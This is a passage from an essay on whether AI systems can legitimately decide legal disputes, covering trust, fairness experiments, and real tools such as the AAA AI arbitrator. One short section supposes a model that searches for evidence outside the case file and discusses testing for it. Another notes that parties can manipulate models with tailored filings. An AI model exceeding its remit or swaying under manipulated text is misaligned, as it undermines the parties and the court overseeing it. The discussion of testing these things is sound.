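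People can also rely on something unwillingly. In *Credible LLMs*, the philosopher Löschke (2025) retells the example of a climber who must get down a mountain before dark or freeze. She doubts that her one old rope will hold, but she relies on it because she has no alternative. A court's users can be in the same position. If 10,000 people a year bring their disputes to a program because the human court has a five-year queue, they are relying on the program, but this doesn't show that they trust it or are wise to rely on it.

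### Trusting the court

Most litigants know nothing about their judge before the hearing. If they trust anyone, they trust the court to appoint honest judges, hear appeals and remove people who take bribes. A defender of AI judges can argue that this trust doesn't need a human on the bench. People run the court, and they can have goodwill and be held responsible, so the court meets Ryan's conditions even if its software doesn't. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes a similar view of hospitals, treating talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

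This reply is fairly convincing. A seller who learns that officials installed a program without testing it can reasonably feel that the court betrayed him. Likewise, the victims of the Robodebt scheme had a complaint against the government, whatever they thought of its software.

People trust courts partly because they trust the individuals in them. In a court with 200 human judges, each judge can notice that something is wrong and refuse to go along with it. If a program decides the cases, the public has to trust the few officials who chose it and check it. Those officials rely on the program on everyone else's behalf, so the public's trust in them is well placed only if they have good grounds for doing so.

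### Credibility

Löschke proposes credibility as a standard between reliability and trustworthiness. His proposal, which he describes as work in progress, is for language models as advisers, not as judges. He thinks reliability is too little to ask of an adviser, because advice is supposed to give people reasons. The rope gave the climber no new reason to get off the mountain, since she already had one. Trustworthiness can be the wrong standard, because a trustworthy adviser, such as a close friend, cares about how your whole life is going. A credible adviser knows her subject and aims at the truth about it. During the pandemic, a virologist could credibly say how many people would probably end up in intensive care without a lockdown, but not whether the government should order one, because she wasn't an expert on what it would do to schoolchildren.

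Löschke thinks a language model can't aim at the truth because it has no states of mind. Its designers would have to build in what we expect of credible experts. The model should present information without nudging people towards a decision, be able to tell them things they don't want to hear, and make clear where its expertise ends.

These requirements suit a judge better than goodwill does, since a judge should also care more about the truth than about what either side wants. They would fit poorly with Volokh's program, which is meant to persuade its readers. The last requirement is easier to meet in court than it might seem, because if the file doesn't show whether the seller mentioned the noise, the program can say so and rule against whichever side had to prove the point, as a human judge would.

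However, Löschke also thinks that an AI's advice should never settle the matter, and that people should treat it as weighty evidence, consider it alongside whatever else they know, and decide for themselves. The seller could treat a ruling as evidence in this way and remain convinced that he gave a proper warning. But he would still have to pay the £500, because the ruling binds him whatever he believes. Löschke's proposal is therefore a good test for an AI that advises a judge, but an incomplete standard for an AI judge, because being credible doesn't give anyone the right to settle a dispute.

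### What a court would have to check

A court that wants to rely on a program needs to know that the program's score on a set of test cases will still indicate how well it performs next year, after the supplier has changed it and lawyers have studied it.

An updated program can decide many cases differently even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 3% of car disputes wrong. If their errors don't overlap at all, the two versions disagree about 6% of cases, so 600 out of 10,000 disputes would have a different winner under the new version. The court wouldn't see this by comparing error rates. It would have to run both versions on the same files and look at every ruling that changed.

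The score is even less informative where people disagree about the right answer. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave four language models three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four would usually redirect a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a bridge, or letting a patient die who would otherwise have survived, Claude was very hesitant and the other three were quite willing. The researchers then told the models which moral theory to follow. Gemini readily adapted its answers, but Llama barely changed its own.

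Courts make moral judgments when they decide how much blame a burglar deserves, even though they don't decide trolley cases. If a court switched to another company's model, its sentencing policy might change without anyone having voted for the change, and instructions to the new model might not undo it. Engel's experiment shows that a court can learn a good deal about a model's moral leanings by testing it before use. The experiment compared models from different companies, so it doesn't show how much successive versions of one model differ.

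**Resistance to tailored filings.** A test on old cases shows how a program handles documents that nobody wrote for it. Once it decides real disputes, the parties have a strong incentive to tailor their filings to it. Engel warns that they can manipulate language models in ways that a supervising judge would not easily notice. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) cites research in which deliberately misleading text reduced a reading program from near-human performance to guesswork. That program was much weaker than current models, so the effect on them may differ in size.

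Wording can sway human judges too, and lawyers learn what each judge likes to hear. But when every court uses the same program, a car dealer who files 2,000 claims a year can learn which wording wins and use it across the country, while a private seller who goes to court once in his life has no chance to learn this. A court could hire people to attack the program before it goes into use, and again with each new version. It could also show both sides exactly what text the program received, because each side has the best reason to look for tricks in the other's text.

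**Staying within the remit.** Parties ask a court to decide a particular dispute on the evidence they submit. If an arbitrator rules on an issue the parties never referred to him, a court can set aside his award. A program likewise should not search for the seller's old posts about cars, or award £700 to a buyer who asked for £500.

A more capable system won't necessarily be better at obeying limits. Suppose a supplier's new model writes better opinions than the old one but sometimes looks for evidence outside the case file. A court could reduce the risk by giving the model access only to the file. It should also test obedience to limits separately from legal skill, because the better opinions wouldn't reveal the problem. A court that didn't run such tests, or couldn't see the supplier's results, would have little basis for expecting the model to stay within its limits.

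### John Smith's day in court

Whether people would accept AI judges is a separate question. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 42% of Americans found it acceptable to use a program to assess the risk posed by people up for parole, and 56% found it unacceptable. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* mentions a more favourable early result, from an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. These studies came before most people had used a language model, so they are mainly of historical interest.

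The most detailed experiments are in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). In September 2020, the researchers recruited 1,710 people, sampled to represent the US population, and gave each one a story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one story, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail. In the third, he has robbed a bank, the teller has died of a heart attack, and he faces between five and fifteen years in prison for manslaughter. John loses in every story: he is refused the refund, refused bail, or sentenced to the full fifteen years.

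The researchers randomly varied three other things. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke at the hearing to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision was either interpretable, because it followed a flowchart that anyone could check, or too complex to explain in simple terms. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

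In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The results were very similar:

| Change in the story | Effect on fairness, 2020 | Effect on fairness, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable instead of not | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated algorithms about half a point less fair than humans on a seven-point scale. But they rated an algorithm as fairer when it offered a hearing, and when John could understand its decision. In the 2021 experiment, those two improvements add up to 0.582 points, almost exactly the size of the gap. An algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a human who offered neither, and the difference was not statistically significant.

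Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who offers a hearing and an interpretable decision gains at least as much from them as a program does, so the gap between human and machine judges would remain if every court offered both. Offsetting is useful where a program can cheaply give people something that human judges can't afford to give them, such as a hearing in every small claim.

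A language model might not deserve all of that credit. With the flowchart, anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and how changing it would affect the outcome. Readers can't work this out from a well-written opinion, particularly if the stated reasons aren't the ones that decided the case.

The Nation (2026) claims that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard. The experiments are some evidence against this, since people rated a hearing before an algorithm as better than no hearing. But the participants only read about John's hearing. Someone who had explained his own life to a computer and then lost might rate the hearing lower.

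### Why did people prefer the human?

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he'd had a good chance to voice his arguments. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap in the bail experiment, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, beliefs about understanding for 12.0%, and beliefs about the chance to be heard for only 2.0%.

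If this is right, people preferred human judges mostly because they expected them to do a better job, and less because they wanted a human touch. That would help Volokh's argument, because better programs could then close the gap. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers say they cannot verify. They varied who decided the case but only measured participants' beliefs about accuracy. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it as both unfair and inaccurate for that reason alone.

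The scores also differed between stories. By the researchers' estimates, participants gave 3.6 for fairness to a human arbitrator who refused the camera refund, and 4.4 to an algorithm that sent John to prison for fifteen years. This is odd, because hardly anyone would want an algorithm to decide the prison sentence but object to a human deciding the refund. Perhaps participants felt that the bank robber deserved to lose and the man with the smudged camera didn't. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly reflected what they thought of the result.

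The size of the gap did not differ significantly between the stories, which counts against the view that people will accept machines for small disputes but not for prison. Fujita and Watamura (2026) suggest that the kind of dispute does matter, but that its effect depends on who is answering. In their study, people's expectations of AI were the strongest predictor of whether they accepted AI judging (η² = 0.252, a large effect by the usual conventions).

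### A human who barely looks

Newer experiments add a human who reviews the algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two of these with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding the human reviewer removed the fairness gap even when the review was minimal, and more review made no difference.

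Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Participants rated AI judges as significantly less fair than human judges, both in procedure and in how they treated people, but rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as those made by a human alone.

There is also some evidence from outside rich countries. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya, in which people saw an AI's influence on a ruling as no less legitimate than a human clerk's. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, 2,246 Kenyans responded to four test cases. But the AI stood in for a law clerk, so the result is weak evidence about how people would see a court with no human judge.

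These averages hide differences between groups. In the 2026 experiments with 7,651 people, the human reviewer closed the gap completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. A 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also reviews, found that people preferred human judges overall, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did. The two studies asked different questions, so they may both be right. Someone who expects little from human judges could be more open to an AI judge and also less reassured by a human reviewer. A court that looked only at the average would miss the opinions of people who may have more reason than most to worry about how it treats them.

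### Perceived and justified legitimacy

Engel distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, a court is legitimate if people believe it is. In the prescriptive sense, it is legitimate if people really have a duty to obey it. We can call these perceived and justified legitimacy. A court can have either without the other, since one whose judges secretly take bribes may be popular, and an honest one may be hated because a newspaper lied about it.

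The experiments measure perceived legitimacy or something close to it. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, for example, asked people how legitimate they thought a judge's decision-making process was, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely". A high score shows only that the respondents thought the process was legitimate.

Engel thinks people's view of a government's legitimacy does not always match how well it performs. They may not know about its successes or failures. Governments also try to make themselves liked, and he points out that they can now use AI to tailor what they tell each citizen. A ministry could therefore raise support for its AI court without improving the court's rulings.

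The experiments with a human reviewer show how much the two kinds of legitimacy can differ. A judge who spends thirty seconds approving a program's ruling probably won't catch its mistakes, yet participants were as content with minimal review as with a human deciding alone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and their colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight makes a flawed program look respectable.

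People can also be too suspicious of machines. *Robophobia*, a law review article, argues that bias against machines that make decisions is bad for us, and that rejecting self-driving cars because of one fatal accident would be a mistake. If the seller prefers a human judge who is wrong 5% of the time to a program that is wrong 3% of the time, he may be making a similar mistake, or he may care about something besides errors, such as having a fellow citizen decide his case. We can't tell which from his answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

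Some conditions of justified legitimacy do not depend on anyone's attitude. Engel describes a rule of German constitutional law that people who exercise state power must be appointed through a chain of decisions that leads back to parliament. An AI judge that nobody with the proper authority had appointed would not meet this condition, however popular it was.

Acceptance still matters. In *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, Flórez Rojas (2025) argues that legal legitimacy depends on both normative correctness and a social acceptance that grows out of trust. There are practical reasons to agree with at least the second half. Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so fewer people may obey a court that everyone resents, even if it is accurate. A government can use surveys to spot this risk and to learn what litigants value, such as a hearing.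 A court that wants to respect litigants has some reason to provide what they value.

It is harder to tell from a survey why people value having a human judge. In another experiment that Engel describes, participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for a say in which organisations got it. When offered more influence, they were willing to pay more for it and paid their tax more honestly. Most of them expected the others to vote for their own favourites, and Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants mainly wanted influence to get the result they preferred, rather than for the sake of taking part. People who say they want a human judge might similarly want one because they expect better rulings.

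A survey could test this by changing what people believe about accuracy. Participants in the 2020 and 2021 experiments were all told that the algorithm was highly competent, but many apparently still thought it less accurate than the human. Researchers could instead show people both judges' rulings in cases where the truth came out later, and let them count the mistakes. If the fairness gap then disappeared, most people's objection would be that AI should not judge yet. If it persisted among people who accepted that the program made fewer mistakes, they would probably be objecting to machine judges as such. Whether they were right would depend on arguments like those of Tasioulas and of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, not on how many people agreed.

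## Where do AI systems decide disputes now, and what is reserved to humans?

The people in those experiments rated fictional AI judges. Real courts mostly use AI for one part of a judge's work. Some programs sort files, and others write the reasons for a result that a judge has already chosen. In private arbitration, a program now also proposes the result, which a human arbitrator then adopts or changes.

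### Sorting appeals and writing reasons

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and the University of Brasília began work on a program called VICTOR in 2018. The court takes a constitutional appeal from a lower court only if the issue matters to people beyond the two parties. Once it has ruled on such an issue, lower courts apply the ruling to other appeals that raise it. VICTOR reads the appeals and suggests which of the court's listed issues each one raises. According to the court, this took staff about 44 minutes and takes VICTOR about five seconds.

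VICTOR only assists, because a person can reject the label it gives an appeal. But that label can come close to settling the case. If VICTOR files a pensioner's appeal under the wrong issue and nobody notices, whether she gets her money will depend on a ruling about a different question.

In China, the Supreme People's Court has promoted "smart courts" for about a decade. These courts take filings and hold hearings online, and use software to find similar cases for judges. In 2024 the intermediate court in Shenzhen introduced a language model that drafts opinions. *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, 2024) describes how judges there work with such a model. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises the reasons and issues the judgment.

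This leaves the result with a human, as most people ask, but it separates deciding from giving reasons. Paar, the legal researcher who thinks AI opinions only look like judgments, wants those to be one process. Suppose the judge in the car dispute leans towards the buyer, and the model writes her two good pages on why a remark about noise isn't a warning. It would have written two good pages for the seller if she had leaned the other way, so she can learn very little from the quality of the draft about whether she was right. Liu and Li worry that the arrangement reinforces what judges already believe, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

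China's Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI must not decide in a judge's place, however far the technology develops, and that judges are responsible for judgments. If the court only wants someone it can discipline for bad rulings, its reason is instrumental, and an official who approved the program might fill that role instead. But the ban makes no exception for better technology, which fits better with a constitutive reason, that being made by a human is part of what makes a decision a judgment.

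Estonia does not have AI judges, though it often appears on lists of countries that do. In March 2019, Wired reported that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Many outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). Nearly three years later, the ministry published a denial, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), which calls the Wired article misleading and says that no such project, or even ambition, had existed. The ministry was looking for ways to automate steps in court procedure, including some procedural decisions.

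An Estonian court would also face a constitutional obstacle. Ellex's *Robot judge* summarises an article by Karl Joonas Kendla on the "monopoly of justice", a principle that allows only human judges within the judiciary to make judicial decisions. The principle is meant to protect rulings from outside influence. Kendla therefore asks what safeguards an AI decision-maker would need to remain independent and impartial, which implies that a machine's decision could count as a ruling.

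### The AI arbitrator

The closest thing to an AI judge on the market is probably the "AI arbitrator" that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened to American construction firms in November 2025. The AAA is a non-profit that has administered private arbitration since 1926. According to its launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the program handles only disputes between two parties who both opt in and argue entirely in writing. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), and refined it with help from experienced arbitrators and construction lawyers.

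A case runs roughly like this:

1. The parties upload their claims, evidence and legal authorities, and correct the program's descriptions of them.
2. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, and either party may object to the choice.
3. The program writes a summary of the case with a timeline and a list of key issues. The parties comment on it.
4. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments and confirms the structure of the analysis. The program then analyses the key issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
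5. The program drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues it.

Despite its name, the AAA AI Arbitrator is an assistant. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes every award as the human arbitrator's own and makes that person responsible for catching the program's mistakes. In Shenzhen, the judge picks a winner before the model writes the reasons. The AAA's program instead proposes a winner, with reasons, and the arbitrator has to find something wrong with the draft if she wants a different one.

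According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, parties see the AI's summaries but not its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. A builder who loses therefore can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed the draft. Arbitrators working without AI also keep their drafts private, but they write those drafts themselves.

The AAA's figures for the tool deserve some caution. Its product page promises cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a different estimate from the AAA, that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would make them 40–50% faster if the ends of the two ranges correspond. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the program had not produced its first award by March 2026, so the early figures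 didn't come from a record of completed cases.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, attributes the slow start partly to the need for both sides to agree. Agreement is hard to get once a dispute has begun, because a party that expects to lose has little reason to accept a faster procedure. For comparison, people filed 580,000 cases with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, according to its home page, *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. The same page now offers the AI arbitrator for commercial as well as construction disputes, though the product page still mentions only construction.

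Volokh thought arbitration would be a good place to test AI judges because the parties can consent to it. The AAA has made the test easier by excluding cases that depend on witnesses or credibility. The gearbox dispute, though small, would be ineligible because someone has to decide whether to believe the seller about the test drive. D'Amato left such claims out of his 1977 proposal for the same reason.

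He also expected lawyers to use the computer mostly before trial, to predict who would win. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a product for roughly this purpose, the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI arbitrator's analysis to one party's documents and returns a non-binding simulated decision.

### An award with invented authorities

Some arbitrators have apparently used AI without asking the parties. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case, a Montreal care home claimed about C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for a period of almost two years before its first resident arrived. The authority refused to pay in 2021, and their agreement gave the home 90 days to dispute the refusal in writing. The association that represents such homes gave notice nearly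 three years later. An arbitrator heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as too late.

In April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan of Quebec set aside an arbitral award that relied on case law and legal writing that didn't exist, which suggested that AI had helped to draft it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this was probably the first time a state court had set aside an AI-drafted award. Quebec courts may not reconsider the merits of an award, and even an error of law is usually not enough to annul one. Sheehan also rejected the argument that the 90-day notice limit made the result contrary to public policy, since the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar clause. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that he set the award aside because relying on invented authorities undermined the integrity of the process, and that using AI was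 not in itself a ground.

This should trouble defenders of AI judges who care only about results, because the same outcome would probably have stood if real precedents had supported it.

Sheehan gave several reasons why an arbitrator may not hand over the decision. The parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten people and were entitled to have that person decide. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. Public confidence in arbitration depends on both. And a decision-maker often discovers that her first impression was wrong only when she tries to write down the reasons for it. This last point applies with some force to Shenzhen, where the model writes the first draft of the reasons and the judge may never discover such a mistake.

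Of these reasons, the ones about confidence and writing are instrumental. The one about choice concerns what the parties are owed under their agreement, and it would support an AI arbitrator if they had chosen one. None of the reasons is constitutive. Sheehan also allowed arbitrators to use research assistants, clerks and translators, as long as the decision-maker remained responsible for the drafting.

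His list of AI's general dangers is weaker, because parts of it describe older software. He writes that programs follow a set logic towards a predetermined result and are therefore too rigid for discretionary decisions. Language models have nearly the opposite fault, since rewording a question can change their answer. He also warns that whatever someone types into an AI tool may appear in its replies to strangers. That is a good reason to keep a case file out of a public chatbot, but a court could run a closed system.

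American courts may be less willing to step in. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with a video game company. A federal court in California dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts overturn awards on only a few grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

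### California's ban

A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the text and records that the final version passed by 75 votes to 0 in one house and 39 to 0 in the other.

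The phrase "any part" is broad. The AAA's program picks out the key issues, analyses them and drafts an award, and choosing the key issues seems clearly to be part of deciding a case. The AAA can reply that its arbitrators delegate nothing, because they review everything and can change it. The law makes no exception for parties who would prefer an AI decision, and Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) treats it as an open question whether party consent and human review will satisfy legislatures that insist on a human decision.

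The ban covers only generative AI, which the law defines as systems that can produce synthetic content such as text or images. D'Amato's regression would produce a number, so an arbitrator who let it pick the winner could at least argue that she had complied. The law restricts judges less than arbitrators, only telling the state's Judicial Council to revisit an existing standard for judges in light of newer AI. This seems backwards, because people who go to arbitration can agree to let a machine decide, while a defendant in court can't.

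The text does not explain why arbitrators must not delegate. According to Mayer Brown, the bill's author said that these decisions should be "made by people, not algorithms", which restates the rule without giving a constitutive or instrumental reason for it. The rule may also conflict with federal law. Horton told Bloomberg, while the bill was still before the legislature, that a categorical ban on AI could violate Supreme Court precedents against state policies that interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State, doubted that courts would enforce an award made without a human, even though the federal act tells them to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms.

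### Line calls and strike zones

Outside the law, people already accept binding decisions from machines without beliefs. At Wimbledon and on the men's professional tour, cameras and software have replaced line judges and called every ball in or out since 2025. Players cannot contest the calls, and the system's sincerity is not a concern.

The line-calling system estimates where the ball landed, and the estimate can be wrong. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, an earlier version showed one of Rafael Nadal's shots touching the line by about a millimetre, and Roger Federer asked the umpire to switch it off. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans pointed out in 2008 that the system's average error was then 3.6 millimetres, although the picture on the screen showed no uncertainty. The system therefore could not reliably determine whether a ball that close to the line was in. Nadal's shot counted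 as in because the rules made the system's answer final, which is authoritative judgment in the sense used here.

Making a question measurable can require changing the rule, as it did in baseball. Since the 2026 season, pitchers, catchers and batters in the US major leagues have been able to challenge a human umpire's ball or strike call, and cameras then settle it. The old strike zone ran from below the batter's kneecap to a point on his torso, as he stood ready to swing. For the cameras, the league replaced this with a rectangle as wide as home plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. In a spring 2025 trial, players won about 52% of their challenges to umpires' calls.

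A legislature could do the same to the law on used cars. It might define a warning as a signed note that names the faulty part, and a program could then check for the note. But a seller who had warned the buyer aloud that the gearbox was about to fail would lose because he had no signed note. Sometimes certainty justifies such results, as with the rule that a will needs witnesses.

Three features might explain why athletes put up with machines: anyone can measure the answer, everyone agreed to the method beforehand, and little is at stake. Some legal questions share one or two of these:

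| Question | Measurable? | Agreed beforehand? | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the serve in? | Yes, within a few millimetres | Yes, by entering the tournament | A point |
| Was the driver speeding? | Yes | No | A fine |
| Did the notice arrive within 90 days? | Yes | Yes, by contract | C$1,225,000 |
| Was "a bit noisy in second" a warning? | No | Only in arbitration | £500 |
| How long should the burglar go to prison? | No | No | Two years of his life |

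Low stakes probably explain the least, since a Wimbledon singles title was worth £3 million in 2025 and a bad call can lose a player the match. Measurement and agreement explain more.

People rarely go to court over things they can measure. The care home in Montreal didn't dispute that its notice was years late. It argued that the law didn't allow the deadline, which no measurement could settle. Where the facts are measurable and the rule is clear, the parties usually settle or pay, as most drivers do when they get a photograph of their car and its speed. Machines are therefore most acceptable in the kinds of disputes that reach court least often, though there are still many unpaid fines and undefended debts.

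Even in sport, someone has to answer for a machine's failure. At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator mistakenly switched off the system on part of Centre Court, and it made no call when a shot by Sonay Kartal landed well out. The umpire stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, who would have won the game if the ball had been called out, lost it. She complained that they had stolen the game from her, though she went on to win the match. The organisers apologised and made it impossible for operators to switch off the tracking by hand. Compared with the victims of Robodebt in the first four years, Pavlyuchenkova had much better recourse, because she knew whom to blame, got an apology quickly and saw the fault fixed.

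At his confirmation hearing in 2005, Chief Justice John Roberts said that a judge's job was to call balls and strikes, like a baseball umpire. In his 2023 annual report on the federal courts, written when language models were new to most lawyers, he used tennis to make the opposite point. A ball either hits the line or doesn't, he wrote, while legal decisions often involve grey areas that need human judgment. He predicted that human judges would be around for a while.

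Roberts's main example was sentencing. A judge has to gauge whether a defendant's remorse is sincere, and clues such as a trembling hand or a moment's hesitation may help her. He added that most people still trust humans more than machines to draw the right inferences from them. Both reasons are instrumental, and the first is doubtful. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of lie-detection experiments and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, barely better than chance. If judges read remorse about as badly, a program that ignored such clues might be fairer to defendants who are bad at showing remorse.

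### Rules that keep judging human

The EU AI Act's list of banned practices doesn't include AI judges, although the Act is often taken to forbid them. Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A tool like the AAA's would probably be classified as high-risk if an arbitral body in Paris offered it. Software that only anonymises judgments or handles office work would not be high-risk.

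Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. For the systems in Annex III, they now begin on 2 December 2027.

Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, contains the case for human judges. It bases the high-risk label on bias, error and opacity, and on the possible effects on democracy and the right to a fair trial. It then says that AI may support judges but that final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity", without giving a separate reason for that requirement. Most of the reasons it does give are instrumental, and bias and error would justify keeping humans in charge only until programs did better. If the legislators meant that humans should remain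 in charge even then, they didn't explain why. Recitals guide how courts read the articles but create no duties of their own, so for a government that wanted an AI small claims court, the right to a fair trial would be a greater concern than this recital.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, made the fuller case in July 2025, arguing for a right to a human judge. One of her grounds is the warning Stern quotes about outside influence on a court's AI. This ground is instrumental, and it is one of the more durable ones, because better models would not remove the risk. But people can normally decline to use a right. If this one works that way, the buyer and the seller could waive it and let an AI system decide their £500 dispute, provided that a five-year queue had not pushed either of them into it.

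UNESCO published non-binding guidelines for AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. They treat AI as an aid to judges rather than a substitute, with humans overseeing it and responsible for the decision. They are based largely on instrumental concerns about protecting rights and avoiding unreliable output.

Some courts have gone further. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, told judges in the district courts under it never to use AI to reach findings, grant relief or write a judgment. It cited dangers to privacy, data security and public trust, and reminded judges that they are fully responsible for what their orders contain. A secure system with a good record would remove at least the first two dangers. Only the point about responsibility could justify a permanent ban, and only if nobody else can take on that responsibility.

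A flat ban on AI in court can be sensible even when the official reason for it is too weak to justify it. A court that allowed AI "when reliable enough" would have to argue about reliability in every case, and the judges assessing it would be the ones who wanted to save time. A flat ban is much easier to enforce. But ease of enforcement doesn't show that no machine should ever judge, which is a reason to review the ban every few years.

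### Sumption and Vos

Lord Sumption, who retired from the UK Supreme Court in 2018, wants the ban to be permanent. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports the case he made in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. He thinks AI can be invaluable for navigating the documents in a complex fraud trial. But he says it can't empathise with people and their "failings and their follies", and he believes that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses are part of judging well. He also expects people to accept defeat less readily if it seems to come from a machine.

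Sumption calls judging "an inherently human business", which sounds like a claim that being human is part of what judging is, but his reasons are mostly about the quality of the judging. If empathy matters because a judge without it misreads people, then we should compare how often judges and programs misread them, and the answer might change from year to year. His remark about moral and emotional response could be a stronger reason if he means, like Susienka, that defendants are owed a judge to whom their lives matter, but he would then face the same objection about judges who have gone numb.

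Some evidence supports Sumption's view of whether people would accept machine judging, since people in the John Smith experiments rated an algorithm as less fair than a human. But in later experiments even a minimal human review closed that gap, so people may accept much more machine judging than he expects if a human gives them the result.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, shares the concern about public confidence but is much less worried. In a 2023 speech to the Law Society of Scotland, he said that AI might at some stage make some decisions, starting with very minor ones. The parties must know which decisions a machine has made, he said, and must always be able to appeal to a human judge. He doubted that people would ever let a machine decide something as personal as a child's welfare, but thought they might come to trust machines in commercial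 and compensation disputes sooner than many expect.

His position is "not yet" for most civil cases and close to "never" for a few. His reasons are instrumental, because they depend on whether the public has confidence in the machine, and he leaves open whether that confidence would be deserved. His line between personal and commercial disputes is plausible, but the John Smith experiments give it little support. The kind of case made no significant difference to the fairness gap in those experiments, though none of the cases was about a child.

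Under Vos's conditions, a program could rule against the seller, but he would know that a program had decided the case and could take his argument about the noisy gearbox to a human judge. The appeal would have to be cheap enough to be worth bringing for a £500 dispute. If it were, many sellers would appeal, and the court would still need some of the judges the program was meant to replace.

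## Is it enough that a human signs the decision?

Vos would let a program rule against the seller and keep a human judge for the appeal. Most rules are more cautious and let AI help as long as a human makes the final decision. That is supposed to ensure that somebody believes the reasons, answers for them, and has thought about this seller or this burglar in particular, which is what defenders of human judges care about. But the seller sees only a signature and can't tell whether the judge spent two hours on the file or thirty seconds.

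### Whose reasons are they?

Suppose the car dispute reaches a judge as forty pages of text messages, a garage report and two statements.

She might have a program condense the file to one page, then decide the case and write the ruling herself. The reasons are her own, but the summary they rest on may have left out something important. If it omits a message in which the seller suggested that a mechanic look at the gearbox, she will give a sincere but mistaken explanation of why he should pay. The seller could notice the omission when she can't, which is a good reason to show both sides the summary, as the American Arbitration Association does.

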